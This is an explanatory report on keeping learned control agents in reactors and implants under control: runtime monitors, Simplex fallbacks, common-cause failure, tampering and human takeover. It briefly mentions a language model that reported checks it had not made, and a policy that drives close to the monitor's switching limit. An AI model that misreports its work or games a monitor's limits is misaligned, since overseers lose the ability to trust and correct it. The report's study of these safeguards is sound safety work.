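Surveillance after approval can provide the large samples that trials lack, because many patients carry the same software. But reports arrive unevenly and without a control group, and an error may already be in thousands of patients by the time a pattern emerges. Reactors provide much less of this evidence. If all of the world's 400 or so power reactors used the same agent and each called on it once a year, 30,000 demands would take 75 years to accumulate.

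### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Since no test programme covers everything, designers can add a detector that compares current inputs with the training data and raises an alarm when they differ too much. The simplest method checks each reading against its usual range, but it misses unusual combinations of readings. A common alternative, the Mahalanobis distance, accounts for how readings normally move together.

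Suppose coolant temperature and pressure have a correlation of 0.95 in the training data. Let a and b be their distances from average, in standard deviations. The squared distance is

D² = (a² + b² − 2 × 0.95 × a × b) / (1 − 0.95²)

D² is about 1 if both readings are one standard deviation high, but 40 if one is high and the other equally low, even though each reading is still only one standard deviation from its mean. With normally distributed data, only one familiar input in a thousand would exceed 13.8, so a designer might set the alarm threshold there. Other detectors use a neural network trained to compress and rebuild familiar inputs, and raise an alarm when it rebuilds a new input badly. Others use several trained policies and check whether they disagree.

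A designer can calculate what share of unfamiliar demands a detector must catch. Suppose 1% of demands are unfamiliar and the agent fails on half of those. Even if the agent never fails on familiar demands and every alarm leads to a safe response, a detector that catches 90% of unfamiliar demands leaves a failure probability of 0.05% per demand. Reducing that to 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000, requires catching at least 98%. False alarms limit how sensitive the detector can be, as with the diagnostic network described earlier.

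Neither Lee and Kim nor Lee and colleagues report how often their systems would recognise an unfamiliar condition. The diagnostic network's accuracy on a healthy plant measures false alarms, not the detection of new faults. Even a measured detection rate would apply only to the kinds of unfamiliar input that the testers supplied. For example, a detector that caught all of 200 simulated sensor faults could still miss up to 1.5% of such faults, and the test would give little indication of how well it would detect a change in the core.

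Slow changes are especially hard for a detector to handle. One that keeps updating its baseline may adapt to a drifting sensor instead of flagging it, while one that never updates may raise more and more alarms as the fuel burns or a patient's disease progresses. In an implant, a detector trained on many patients may also flag a healthy but unusual person's signals as unfamiliar. Training it on that person instead takes time and battery power, and any untreated rhythm problem present during training would become part of the baseline.

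## Independent protection and safe states

Tests can support only a modest claim about a learned agent's reliability, so most designs rely on separate equipment for the rest of the required assurance. The agent acts freely within set limits, and a simpler component that engineers can check thoroughly enforces them.

### The Simplex architecture

The best-known version of this design is the Simplex architecture, which grew out of work by the computer scientist Lui Sha. It has three parts:

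- The advanced controller performs well, but nobody has shown that it is safe. Here, this is the agent.
- The fallback controller performs less well but is simple enough to verify.
- The runtime monitor checks the state of the plant and the agent's commands, and determines which controller acts.

*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the arrangement to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

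*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with the example of sorting a list. Suppose engineers can prove that a slow sorting program is correct but not that a fast one is. They allow the fast program to rearrange items but not to add, change or delete any, and a short check tests whether the result is in order. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is therefore correct whatever errors the fast program contains.

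Control is harder because no short check can confirm that a rod movement is the right one. The monitor can only check whether the fallback could still handle the resulting state. In Sha's design, it rejects commands that fail this test and accepts the rest without confirming that they are right. He cites the Boeing 777, whose normal flight software is complex and was new with the aircraft. The secondary software uses control laws that had been used on the 747 for over 25 years, and the normal software should keep the aircraft in conditions that the secondary software can handle.

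*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes Simplex as separating capability from authority. Designers can make the agent as capable as possible, but its authority over the equipment depends on the monitor at every step.

Reactors used a similar arrangement long before Simplex was named. Unlike Simplex, the reactor protection system measures only the state of the plant, not the controller's commands, and it shuts the reactor down instead of taking over control. A plant could use both, with a monitor to replace bad commands well before the plant reaches a trip limit and the protection system as a backup.

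### One control cycle

Suppose an agent moves a reactor's control rods once a second, and the designers want power to stay at or below 105%. Each cycle has three steps:

1. Sensors report the power, and the agent proposes a rod movement.
2. The monitor compares the reported power with a switching limit.
3. Below the limit, the rods move as the agent proposed. At or above it, the monitor discards the proposal and the fallback inserts the rods.

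The switching limit must be below 105% because power can keep rising for a while after the switch. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the fallback can keep the system within its limits from then on. It explains that a common way to set the switching limit is to shrink the recoverable region by the furthest the system can move in one time step.

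In the example, suppose power can rise by at most 0.5 percentage points a second, the fallback needs three seconds to stop a rise, and the power gauge may read up to one point low. Then

switching limit = 105 − (0.5 × 3) − (0.5 × 1) − 1 = 102%

The three subtracted terms cover the rise while the fallback takes effect, the rise during one cycle, and the gauge error. If the designers left them out and switched at 105%, power could reach 108%. If the fallback needed eight seconds instead of three, the larger margin would lower the switching limit to 99.5%, and the agent could never run the reactor at full power.

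The fallback also needs enough spare capacity. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), the fallback corrects an angle with a force proportional to the error, up to a maximum. The switching limit is strictly below the angle at which the force reaches that maximum, so the force can still increase when the fallback takes over.

A monitor can also check the proposed command itself. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) uses a rule of this form:

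action = u if V(f(x, u)) ≤ 0, and otherwise b(x)

Here x is the present state, u is the agent's proposal, f predicts the next state, and b is the fallback. Designers have checked in advance that the function V is zero or negative only in states where the fallback can keep the system safe. At 102.5% power, such a monitor could let the agent insert the rods but stop it from withdrawing them, whereas the simple limit would take control away in both cases. The drawback is that the monitor relies on a model of the plant. In this paper, V is a trained neural network, and the advance check used another network that approximates how the system behaves under the fallback, so the proof depends on the accuracy of that approximation.

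Opinions differ on how much to prove about the fallback. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one school that requires extensive verification of the fallback, monitor and switching logic, and another that makes no assumptions about the fallback. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) takes the second approach and replaces advance proof of the fallback with checks during operation. This helps when the fallback is too complex to prove correct, but safety then depends almost entirely on those checks.

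Designers also have to specify what happens after the fallback takes control. In the traditional design, it stays in control permanently, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019). The design in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) instead returns control to the advanced controller once the system is safe and stable. In the reactor example, returning control at 101.9% could let the agent raise the power again at once, so a lower return limit would be sensible. Phan and colleagues also retrain the agent after it causes a switch, and one of their test cases is a simulated artificial pancreas. Retraining may remove the error, but the earlier test results no longer apply to the retrained agent.

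### The four-premise argument

A common defence of learned control is that the protection system makes the agent's errors harmless. The argument needs four premises:

1. The protection detects every dangerous state that the agent can cause, early enough to act.
2. The protection is independent, so a fault that misleads the agent does not also disable the protection.
3. A safe state exists, and the protection can put the system into it and keep it there.
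4. The agent does not call on the protection too often.

If all four assumptions hold, the agent's errors will rarely do harm, regardless of how the agent works internally. The assumptions are plausible for the PUR-1 experiment, where the software moved a weak auxiliary rod and, according to Idaho National Laboratory, the reactor's own safety controls could override it. They are harder to defend for power reactors and implants.

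### Harm inside the limits

Protection acts when a measurement crosses a limit, so it works best against large, fast errors. It can miss harm that stays inside the limits, such as a pacemaker's endless loop or weeks of badly chosen brain stimulation within the range the clinician set.

A monitor can also use the wrong measurement. For example, a monitor that let an agent stop emergency injection whenever the pressuriser's water level was high would have permitted the operators' mistake at Three Mile Island.

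The first premise is easiest to satisfy when the harm depends on something the system delivers itself. Sha gives the example of a pump that gives a patient painkillers after surgery at the press of a button. Nobody can verify the patient's decisions, and the drug can kill, yet the pump as a whole has to be safe. It can cap the dose over a period of hours because it records exactly how much it has delivered. A brain stimulator can also record how much current it has delivered, but the right amount depends on the patient's condition, which it can only estimate.

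### Common-cause failure

Independence has the largest effect on the numbers. Let D be the number of demands on the protection each year, q its probability of failure on demand, and c the share of demands that come from a fault which also blinds it. Then

accidents per year = D × [c + (1 − c) × q]

An accident here means a demand that the protection fails to meet, which would not always damage the core.

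| Demands a year | Failure probability on demand | Share of demands that also blind the protection | Accidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | None | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 0.0101 |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 0.0100 |
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.0002 |
| 12 | 1 in 10,000 | None | 0.0012 |

If a shared fault is behind just 1% of demands, accidents become about 100 times more frequent. If 400 reactors used the same agent, they would have one accident in 25 years between them at the rate in the first row, and about four a year at the rate in the second. Making the protection equipment itself 100 times more reliable, as in the third row, hardly reduces the accident rate.

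Sensors are one source of shared faults. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a safety filter that shares a corrupted camera stream or map with the planner can reproduce a common-cause failure, and says that designers must report which sensors each part depends on. If a reactor agent and its monitor read the same drifting power gauge, the monitor will not detect the agent's error. The protection system should have its own gauges, but gauges of the same model, calibrated by the same technician, can still drift together.

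Software components can also share more than their designers intended. Sha lists three properties to verify: faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple component, the simple component always runs on time, and it still works under every fault the designers have assumed. The second property fails if the agent and monitor share a processor and the agent uses all the processor's time. Sha's group proposed putting the trusted part on a separate programmable chip, where faults in the operating system could not affect it. A power plant has room for such separation. In an implant, the agent and monitor would probably share a battery and the wire into the heart or brain.

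Common causes matter a great deal even in mature equipment, as operating records show. Idaho National Laboratory (1998) studied the protection systems of reactors built by Babcock & Wilcox and attributed more than 99% of their unavailability to common-cause failures. Its companion 1998 study of Combustion Engineering reactors put the share at about 99%. The overall failure rates were roughly one to eight per million demands, far better than the 1 in 10,000 in the example. Duplicate equipment had protected against nearly all random breakdowns, so most of the remaining risk came from causes that disable several duplicates at once.

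The Babcock & Wilcox study also calculated how much a manual trip would reduce the failure probability, assuming for both designs that the operator failed to act once in 100 times. The reduction was about 99% for the design at the Oconee plant but only 48% for the one at Davis-Besse, presumably because more of the likely faults at Davis-Besse were in equipment that the manual trip also requires.

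Experts do not always predict correctly which shared fault matters most. In 1983, both trip breakers at the Salem plant in New Jersey failed to open on an automatic signal, and the operators had to shut the reactor down by hand. In most published estimates for Westinghouse reactors, shared breaker failures dominated the protection system's unavailability. Idaho National Laboratory's *Westinghouse Reactor Protection System* used data from 1984 to 1995 and found that these failures contributed less than 10% of the unavailability, assuming no manual shutdown. Changes made after Salem may explain part of the difference.

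These studies cover faults shared among parts of the protection system. They give no figure for faults shared between the protection system and a learned agent, because power reactors have no such agents. Testing could not easily supply one either, because by the 3/n rule, showing that c is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 demands without a shared fault. The claim therefore has to rest mainly on a design with separate sensors, power supplies and software. Some newer plants add a separate backup that can trip the reactor and start emergency equipment if a common cause disables the main protection system.

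### Safe states and backup modes

Some machines have an obvious safe state. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), a simulated car is safe once it has stopped. One version of the safety monitor simulated what would happen if a fallback controller took over, and let the agent act only if the car could still stop safely. The car had no safety violations with this version. Another version used a neural network to estimate the danger, which reduced violations but did not guarantee safety.

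After a reactor trips, its decay heat must still be removed. Tripping the reactor is therefore a good fallback for an agent that moves control rods, as long as separate equipment handles the cooling. An agent that manages cooling after an accident cannot rely on a trip as its fallback, because the reactor has already tripped.

No single action is safe in every accident for an agent that controls emergency coolant injection in a nuclear plant. Continued injection helps after a pipe break but does harm after a steam generator tube rupture. Leaving injection on is probably the better default, since an uncovered core is usually the greater danger. But someone still has to diagnose the accident and take over, so the fallback in an emergency is likely to be the crew.

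Safe states vary just as much among implants. Constant stimulation is a good safe state for an adaptive brain stimulator. Most patients have already lived with it, though a clinic should periodically check that the stored settings still suit them. A defibrillator with a learned classifier could return to written rules with a high heart-rate threshold, which did well in the MADIT-RIT trial.

Turning off a pacemaker is not safe for a patient who depends on it, so manufacturers provide a simple backup pacing mode. Boston Scientific's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2024) describes one called Safety Mode, which a pacemaker in the company's ACCOLADE family enters if it resets three times in 48 hours. The device then stops using the patient's own settings and paces only the ventricles (both of them if it has a wire for each) at a fixed 72.5 beats a minute. The clinic cannot adjust the Safety Mode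 settings.

In some of these pacemakers, a battery defect makes the voltage dip when the device uses more power, for example to communicate by radio. The dips cause resets, which trigger Safety Mode. By December 2024, Boston Scientific had confirmed 697 such malfunctions among about 203,000 devices at increased risk, or one in 290. About 70% of the switches to Safety Mode happened while staff were checking the device in a clinic.

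Safety Mode, the pacemaker's backup mode, can itself interrupt pacing. It senses the heartbeat between the tip of the wire and the pacemaker's metal case, a path that also picks up electrical activity from the chest muscles. The device may register this activity as heartbeats and withhold pulses the patient needs. Safety Mode also disables the response to a magnet, so holding one over the chest will not restore steady pacing.

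Cardiovascular Business' *FDA announces Class I recall of Boston Scientific pacemakers* quotes the FDA's warning that Safety Mode, the pacemakers' backup mode, cannot be reversed, so the device has to be replaced. Safety Mode also uses stronger pulses and draws on the same weak battery that triggered it. FDA's *Pacemaker Correction* reports four deaths and 2,557 serious injuries associated with the problem as of 18 March 2026. The injury count may include many early replacements, which Boston Scientific had called the most common outcome.

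Safety Mode has probably kept other patients alive when their pacemakers failed, and these numbers do not include them. The case still shows that engineers should test a fallback as carefully as the main controller, including in the patients who depend on it most. A mode that stored each patient's last working settings might suit more people, but it would be more complex and could restore a setting that had caused the problem.

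### Too many demands

Even good protection fails occasionally, so the accident rate rises with the number of demands. The start-up agent of Bae, Kim and Lee broke a limit in about one in eight of its late training runs. If a plant started up twice a year and every broken limit led to a trip, the agent would cause about one trip every four years. If the protection failed on 1 in 10,000 demands, this would add only 0.000025 accidents a year. But the agent would roughly double the rate of unplanned trips at a typical Korean reactor, so the owner would probably object to it before the regulator did.

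Needless trips carry some risk because each one relies on the cooling equipment. NRC's *Issue 112* concerns a 1983 industry proposal that included changing how often plants test their trip equipment. The NRC expected the changes to make the trip slightly less available and needless trips less common, so it had to weigh the extra risk of a failed trip against the benefit of fewer needless ones.

A monitor between the agent and the trip can reduce demands on the trip. If an agent makes 12 dangerous errors a year and an independent monitor stops nine in ten, 1.2 demands a year reach the trip. But designers may be tempted to leave all the caution to the monitor. In *Learning When to Act*, the policy's role is to maximise performance within the limits, not to guarantee safety. A policy trained this way may operate close to the switching limit because its reward doesn't discourage doing so. Designers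 could subtract a penalty from the reward each time the monitor intervenes, and they should count those interventions as failures when testing the agent.

This problem also affects implants, which are far more numerous. If a million patients each needed a backup mode once a year and it failed one time in 10,000, about 100 patients a year would be left without it.

### Tampering and attempts at recovery

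The 1 in 10,000 figure holds only if faults are accidental. Someone who deliberately interferes with a device may choose the conditions in which its safeguards fail, so a probability based on past breakdowns is a poor guide to the risk of tampering. Independence therefore also requires that someone who reaches the controller cannot reach the safeguard by the same route.

The largest known case of a security weakness in pacemakers led to a recall in August 2017. The FDA announced that it covered about 465,000 devices in the United States, made by Abbott (formerly St. Jude Medical). According to FDA's *Firmware Update to Address Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (2017), an unauthorised person could have changed a device's commands, draining the battery or causing wrong pacing. Nobody is known to have exploited the weakness, and the FDA had no reports of harm to patients. The recall required a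 software update, not surgery. *Abbott Extends Cybersecurity Patch to Implantable Defibrillators* (Mulero, 2018) reports that Abbott extended the update to 11 families of defibrillators in April 2018.

The update took about three minutes in a clinic, during which the pacemaker ran in a backup mode at 67 beats a minute. For patients who depend on pacing, the FDA suggested doing the update at a facility where temporary pacing and a replacement device were available. In earlier updates, 0.003% of devices had stopped working completely and 0.023% had lost their settings. At those rates, updating all 465,000 pacemakers would disable about 14 and erase the settings of about 107. The FDA asked doctors to weigh the benefits and risks with each patient rather than telling every patient to have the update.

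In response to the recall, *Security of Pacemakers using Runtime Verification* (Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues) proposed a runtime monitor that the patient would wear like a watch. It would measure the heart's electrical activity through the skin and compare it with five timing rules, such as the longest permitted gap between ventricular beats. A doctor would enter the patient's timing values. The monitor would have no connection to the pacemaker, so tampering with the pacemaker's settings would not change the values stored in the monitor.

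This design does well on independence but poorly on the other premises. The monitor sounds an alarm but cannot correct the pacing. *Towards Safe World Models* holds that runtime assurance also needs a backup and a switching condition. A patient whose pacing stops may faint before anyone can respond to the alarm.

Detection is also uncertain. Pinisetty and colleagues tested the idea in software, on a half-hour recording from one resting patient to which they added artificial atrial pulses. The software could process two heartbeats in about 212 milliseconds, which is fast enough, but they did not measure false alarms or missed tampering. They say it would not detect heartbeats correctly during exercise.

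One of the rules sets a minimum gap between any two ventricular beats, including natural ones. An early natural beat could therefore set off the alarm even if the pacemaker was working properly, and the patient in the recording had such beats. In the paper's worked example, the monitor accepts a delay of 250 milliseconds even though the limit is 210, which is probably a mistake in the write-up.

*Mitigating Cyber-Intrusions in Medical Devices with Agent-Based Self-Healing* (Carreon-Rascon, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which one neural network estimates the probability that a device is under attack. A second, trained by reinforcement learning, goes beyond raising an alarm by choosing which components to reset to predefined instructions. This nearly reverses the Simplex arrangement, because a learned agent supervises the device and the trusted part is the set of states the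 agent can restore. The agent's authority is limited because it can trigger a reset but cannot rewrite the device's instructions.

Tests of the design used a simulated insulin pump, a device that most patients wear outside the body. Each run lasted up to 20,165 minutes, or about two weeks, and an adversary could disable the same component again after each recovery. Without the agent, the simulated patients survived for an average of 1,357 to 1,796 minutes, or about 23 to 30 hours, depending on which component was disabled. With the agent, they survived to the end of every run.

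The comparison shows that recovery is better than no recovery, but not that a learned agent was necessary. A fixed rule that reset every component every five minutes might have done as well, but the comparison did not include one. The paper describes the agent's reward as penalising unnecessary resets, but the formula depends only on whether the estimated risk rises, falls or stays steady. Because the reward relies on the same risk estimate, the second network may never learn to respond to an attack that the first fails to recognise.

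Carreon-Rascon and colleagues call their work an early implementation of a concept. They acknowledge that it covers only a fixed set of attacks and may not carry over to pacemakers or neurostimulators. Resets could be a particular problem for pacemakers. Under a rule like Boston Scientific's, an agent that restarted the whole device three times in two days would put it into backup mode permanently.

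## Human oversight and handover

When no automatic fallback is clearly safe, as with an agent that controls emergency injection, the last safeguard is a person. Designers and regulators often call this human oversight, a term that covers several arrangements with different weaknesses. Bye notes that human oversight is a key concept in the European Union's AI Act, but asks what it requires in practice and whether people can oversee a system without insight into it.

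### Forms of oversight

| Form | In a reactor | In an implant | When an error gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | An operator confirms every rod movement the software proposes | A clinician accepts or rejects a suggested setting | The person approves it |
| Supervising, with power to stop | A crew watches an agent raise power, on site or over a data link | A patient pauses adaptive stimulation | The person notices too late or not at all |
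| Setting limits in advance | Engineers restrict how far a rod can travel | A clinician enters heart-rate zones or a maximum current | The harm occurs inside the limits |
| Reviewing afterwards | Engineers study the records of a start-up | A clinic reads the device's stored recordings | The first time it happens |

Only advisory systems wait for approval, so people oversee an autonomous agent by supervising it, limiting what it can do and reviewing its work. A reactor crew can do all three, as can a remote operator, though the operator depends on the data link for both measurements and commands. A clinician managing an implant mostly sets limits and reviews results. The patient may have some ability to stop the therapy but usually sees none of the device's measurements.

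### The takeover argument

A common defence of agents is that a human can take over if something goes wrong. This requires four things to be true:

1. The person notices the problem.
2. Enough time remains to act.
3. The person understands the situation well enough to choose a better action.
4. The controls work and reach the equipment.

The takeover fails if any one of these four conditions is false. Suppose each holds 90% of the time when the ones before it hold. The takeover then succeeds in 0.9⁴ = 66% of cases, so the human fails to stop about a third of the agent's errors. Perfect controls would raise the success rate only to 73%.

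An operator has to notice an alarm, understand it and act, all within the time available. In the earlier rod-control example, power could rise from the monitor's 102% limit to 105% in as little as six seconds. An operator might press a shutdown button that quickly, but would hardly have time to work out whether the alarm was genuine as well.

### Time budgets

A reactor trip or a defibrillator shock usually has to happen within seconds, too soon for anyone to approve it, so people can only set the rule beforehand and review the result.

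Reactor designers also avoid relying on people early in an accident. They commonly assume that operators do nothing useful for about the first 30 minutes, so automatic or passive equipment has to keep the reactor safe until then. The International Atomic Energy Agency calls this a grace period and gives a typical range of 20 minutes to 12 hours. The exact rule varies:

- Britain's ONR expects safety systems to start automatically for fast faults, typically those that develop in less than 30 minutes.
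- The German safety standard KTA 3501 also uses 30 minutes.
- The American standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 has no single figure. It sets minimum times according to the type of event and what the operators have to do.
- Westinghouse designed its AP1000 reactor to need no operator action for 72 hours after a design-basis accident, the kind of accident a plant must be designed to withstand.

These rules restrict what a safety analysis may assume, but operators may still act sooner. At Three Mile Island, operators cut back the emergency injection within about five minutes.

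Under the half-hour convention, designers cannot count on operators to correct a failed pump in the first 30 minutes, so they should not count on operators to correct an emergency agent either. During that period, independent protection and limits on the agent have to contain its errors. Human takeover is a more reasonable safeguard during the long cooldown that follows, if the crew has kept track of what the agent has been doing.

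### Experiments on automation and takeover

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people keep track. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise a 2014 meta-analysis that several of them had worked on. Each of its 18 studies varied how much of a task was automated and measured how people performed when the automation unexpectedly failed, their situation awareness (how well they knew the current state of the system), or both.

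In a meta-analysis, more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload. But when the automation failed, people who had relied on more of it performed worse and had poorer situation awareness. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. If it holds in control rooms, a more capable agent will leave its supervisors less able to take over when it fails. Wickens and colleagues acknowledge that the meta-analysis included few professional operators in realistic settings.

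In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) looked for the effect in nuclear control rooms by reanalysing four simulator studies connected with the Halden project.

| Study | Participants and task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Classification study, 1998 | Six realistic scenarios that experts had sorted by level of automation | Technical measures could support almost any classification |
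| First procedure experiment, 2002 | Mostly engineers, working alone with partly automated procedures | More efficient routine work, but no effect on handling failures, situation awareness or workload |
| Second procedure experiment, 2002 | Licensed crews, with procedures at four degrees of automation | Better situation awareness, and no significant effect on handling failures or workload |
| Exploratory study, 2009 | Operators supporting automation that took a plant from cold start-up to 50% power | The expected loss of performance did not appear |

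In the exploratory study, the operators' work was the closest to supervising an agent, because the automation ran the whole plant and they stepped in when systems failed. The researchers screened performance data, video, simulator logs and interviews for signs that operators had lost track of the plant. They identified 17 probable cases out of what appear to be 144, then had experts examine each one. The study cannot show how much difference the automation made, because the researchers varied staffing, displays and scenario complexity but do not list a condition with less automation.

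The first procedure experiment provides little evidence about licensed crews. Jamieson and Skraaning describe its participants as mostly engineers, although their summary table lists them as licensed operators. The participants were also free to ignore the automated procedure system.

The second procedure experiment is the strongest of the four, and Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) reported it in full in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Eight crews carried out test procedures on a plant's pressure relief system, by hand and at three degrees of automation. The researchers measured the crews' workload, situation awareness, and handling of failures such as a valve that did not close. Situation awareness rose with automation, contrary to the lumberjack prediction, though the result is borderline (p = 0.05).

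Wickens and colleagues raise five objections:

- The valve failed, but the automated procedure system kept working. The lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation itself.
- The awareness measure asked operators how important various plant measurements were, not what their current values were. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.
- The operators' own ratings suggested that they felt more out of touch as automation increased, but the researchers gave these ratings little weight.
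- Eight crews may have been too few to detect a difference in how they handled failures.
- The experiment had no measure of routine performance, so it could not test the whole trade-off.

Jamieson and Skraaning had already answered some of this in 2018. They said their awareness measure had responded to changes in the scenario, and that experiments using similar methods in the same laboratory had detected the expected effects.

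The objection about which part failed matters most for agents. A crew may well cope better with a stuck valve when working automation helps it, but it needs to take over when the agent itself has gone wrong. The sample size is also a problem. With eight crews, a simple comparison of two conditions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is about 1.2 times its standard deviation across crews. A smaller but still dangerous effect could easily go undetected.

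Few participants in the laboratory studies of automation failure were professionals, and the best control-room study, which did use professionals, did not include such a failure. A direct test would have licensed crews supervise an agent that occasionally gives a plausible but wrong command without triggering an alarm, and would record how long they took to notice and whether they then chose the right response. Until someone runs this test, designers should not assume either that crews will take over reliably or that they will fail to.

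### Monitoring as a job

Bye is concerned about effects that develop over years, which a simulator session cannot show. He asks whether operators who move from running the plant to monitoring it will keep the skill to intervene after long periods without acting, and whether a generation that has only ever monitored will have that skill at all. He also distinguishes a trustworthy system from one that its users trust. Operators may believe a system when it is wrong or ignore it when it is right, so improving the software is not enough to ensure that they supervise it well.

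Bye thinks a system might explain the reasons for its conclusions, and he considers this more useful than showing the inner workings of a neural network, which he does not expect operators to follow. For a proposed cooldown, for example, the display could show the readings behind the diagnosis and how the agent expects the pressure to change. The operators could then check the forecast against the actual pressure.

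He recommends deciding on the operators' role at the start of a design and testing it in simulation, because designers have often left it until last. His main conclusion is that AI should not operate in the control loop without human oversight and control. He allows for exceptions where the worst case is tolerable, such as a reactor on the moon, but expects ordinary plants to need some oversight.

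Bye also suggests that existing methods for estimating human error may still work, since they start from the person's task rather than the technology. This may be too optimistic for language models. In the test described earlier, a model sometimes reported checks it had not made, and methods developed for conventional automation may not allow for this.

### Part 53 and reactors that need no rescuer

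Another approach is to build reactors that stay safe even if nobody takes over. Part 53, an optional set of US rules for commercial nuclear plants, now provides a licensing category for them. The government's online code, eCFR's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), dates its publication to 30 March 2026, and the Nuclear Energy Institute (2026), an industry association, says it took effect on 29 April.

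Part 53 calls such a plant a "self-reliant-mitigation facility". eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* (2026) lists five criteria, which in plainer words are:

1. The plant meets the rule's safety criteria "without reliance upon human action for credited event mitigation".
2. Its risk assessment shows that it can handle the analysed events acceptably without human action.
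3. The functions required for safety do not rely on credited human action.
4. Its response relies exclusively on features that credible human errors cannot disable, and that do not credibly need manual operation when equipment fails.
5. The analysis identifies no important human action needed for appropriate defence in depth.

The fourth criterion requires much more than an emergency plan that does not rely on operators. A plant whose emergency cooling started automatically would still fail it if an operator could credibly switch that cooling off by mistake, as operators did at Three Mile Island.

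At a qualifying plant, "generally licensed reactor operators" run the controls. The NRC licenses them as a class instead of examining and licensing each person. According to the copy of the rule on CustomsMobile, the plant's owner must train and examine them, report their identities to the NRC every year and ensure that the design still meets the five criteria.

The number of staff depends on the plant. Under the older rules, a single running reactor generally needs at least two senior operators and two operators on shift. eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* (2026) instead requires the owner to maintain the staffing set out in an approved plan, which could be smaller. It specifies who may handle the controls but not where they must be, so remote operation is possible but not expressly authorised.

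The same section permits some automatic operation without a human check. In load following, a plant changes its output in response to outside signals, such as demand from the grid. Part 53 allows this if a protection system with extra-cautious limits, an automated control system, or a licensed operator can immediately refuse an unsafe demand, so software can do this instead of a person. Load following is also exempt from the requirement that an operator monitor the plant while other equipment changes its power.

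People still have a role in emergencies that nobody foresaw. A plant's licensee may depart from its licence conditions when public safety immediately requires it and no permitted action would clearly protect the public equally well. At least one senior or generally licensed operator must approve the departure first, and the rule does not allow software to give that approval.

The five criteria concern human action, so they do not determine whether a plant may depend on an agent. If a learned agent had to manage the cooling after an accident, the plant might not rely on a human, but it would rely on the agent. If the plant could not meet its main safety criteria without the agent, the agent would presumably count as safety-related equipment under the rule's definitions, and the owner would have to justify the reliability assumed for it. Part 53 is more favourable to an agent that only improves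 efficiency in a plant that would stay safe without it.

### Part 57 and remote operation

The NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), published on 1 May as a proposed Part 57, would simplify the rules for microreactors, small reactors that companies hope to build in factories and deploy in large numbers. An executive order requires a final version by 23 November 2026, and details may change before then.

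Under Part 57, a plant would count as "operator-independent" if its design shows that no operator action is needed to meet a set radiation dose criterion. Generally licensed operators could run such a plant, and the NRC would approve the staffing plan as part of the licence. The operators must be able to shut the reactor down immediately by hand.

The NRC's proposed microreactor framework gives remote and autonomous operation more prominence than Part 53 does. The law firm Orrick's *NRC Proposes New Framework to Enable High-Volume Microreactor Deployment* (2026) says that the proposal explicitly contemplates both. Power Magazine reports that it could let one licensed operator oversee a fleet of reactors. Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* notes that the NRC asked for comments on the subject, so the details remain open.

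Overseeing a fleet makes it harder for an operator to notice problems in time. Suppose one person oversees 20 reactors, each of which independently needs attention 2% of the time. When one reactor needs help, the chance that at least one of the others also does is 1 − 0.98¹⁹, or 32%. If all 20 run the same agent, a software error or a storm could make many of them need help at once. The data link can also fail, which would disable the remote operator's shutdown button. A reactor could shut itself down whenever the link drops, which is a reasonable fallback if its decay heat can escape without pumps or power.

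The proposal also leaves unresolved how skilled operators need to be. Because safety should not depend on generally licensed operators, they would face lower requirements than individually licensed ones. The NRC would approve how they are examined but would not run the examinations, and their training would not require a full plant simulator. The NRC notes that at some plants "very long periods may elapse" between occasions for manual control. Yet it also wants these operators to be able to depart from the licence in an emergency, because it cannot predict every scenario. Operators with the least practice would then face the decisions that need the most judgement. The owner would have to run a programme to maintain their proficiency, and a useful one would cover unfamiliar faults as well as routine tasks.

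### Overseeing implants from a distance

Implant clinics have supervised large numbers of unattended devices for years, though they usually cannot act at once. A home monitor sends the clinic data on the battery, the wires, heart rhythms and recent treatments. The clinic can generally read a cardiac device this way but not reprogram it. Clinicians can reprogram some neurostimulators remotely. In 2021 the FDA approved an Abbott system that lets them change a patient's stimulation settings during a video call.

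Remote monitoring shortens the delay before a clinician learns of a problem. In the TRUST trial, which Varma and colleagues reported in 2010, 1,339 defibrillator patients had either daily automatic monitoring or ordinary clinic visits. The median time from a rhythm problem to a clinician's evaluation was under two days with monitoring and 36 days without it. Two days is soon enough to deal with a worn wire or repeated needless shocks, but too late to help a patient whose device is failing to treat fibrillation as it happens.

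Earlier notice does not always lead to better outcomes. In the IN-TIME trial of 664 heart failure patients, 10 people died within a year with monitoring and 27 without it. The larger REM-HF trial, with 1,650 patients, found no significant benefit. Devices in IN-TIME transmitted data daily and a central team alerted the clinics, while REM-HF relied on weekly transmissions. This may explain part of the difference in results, as may chance.

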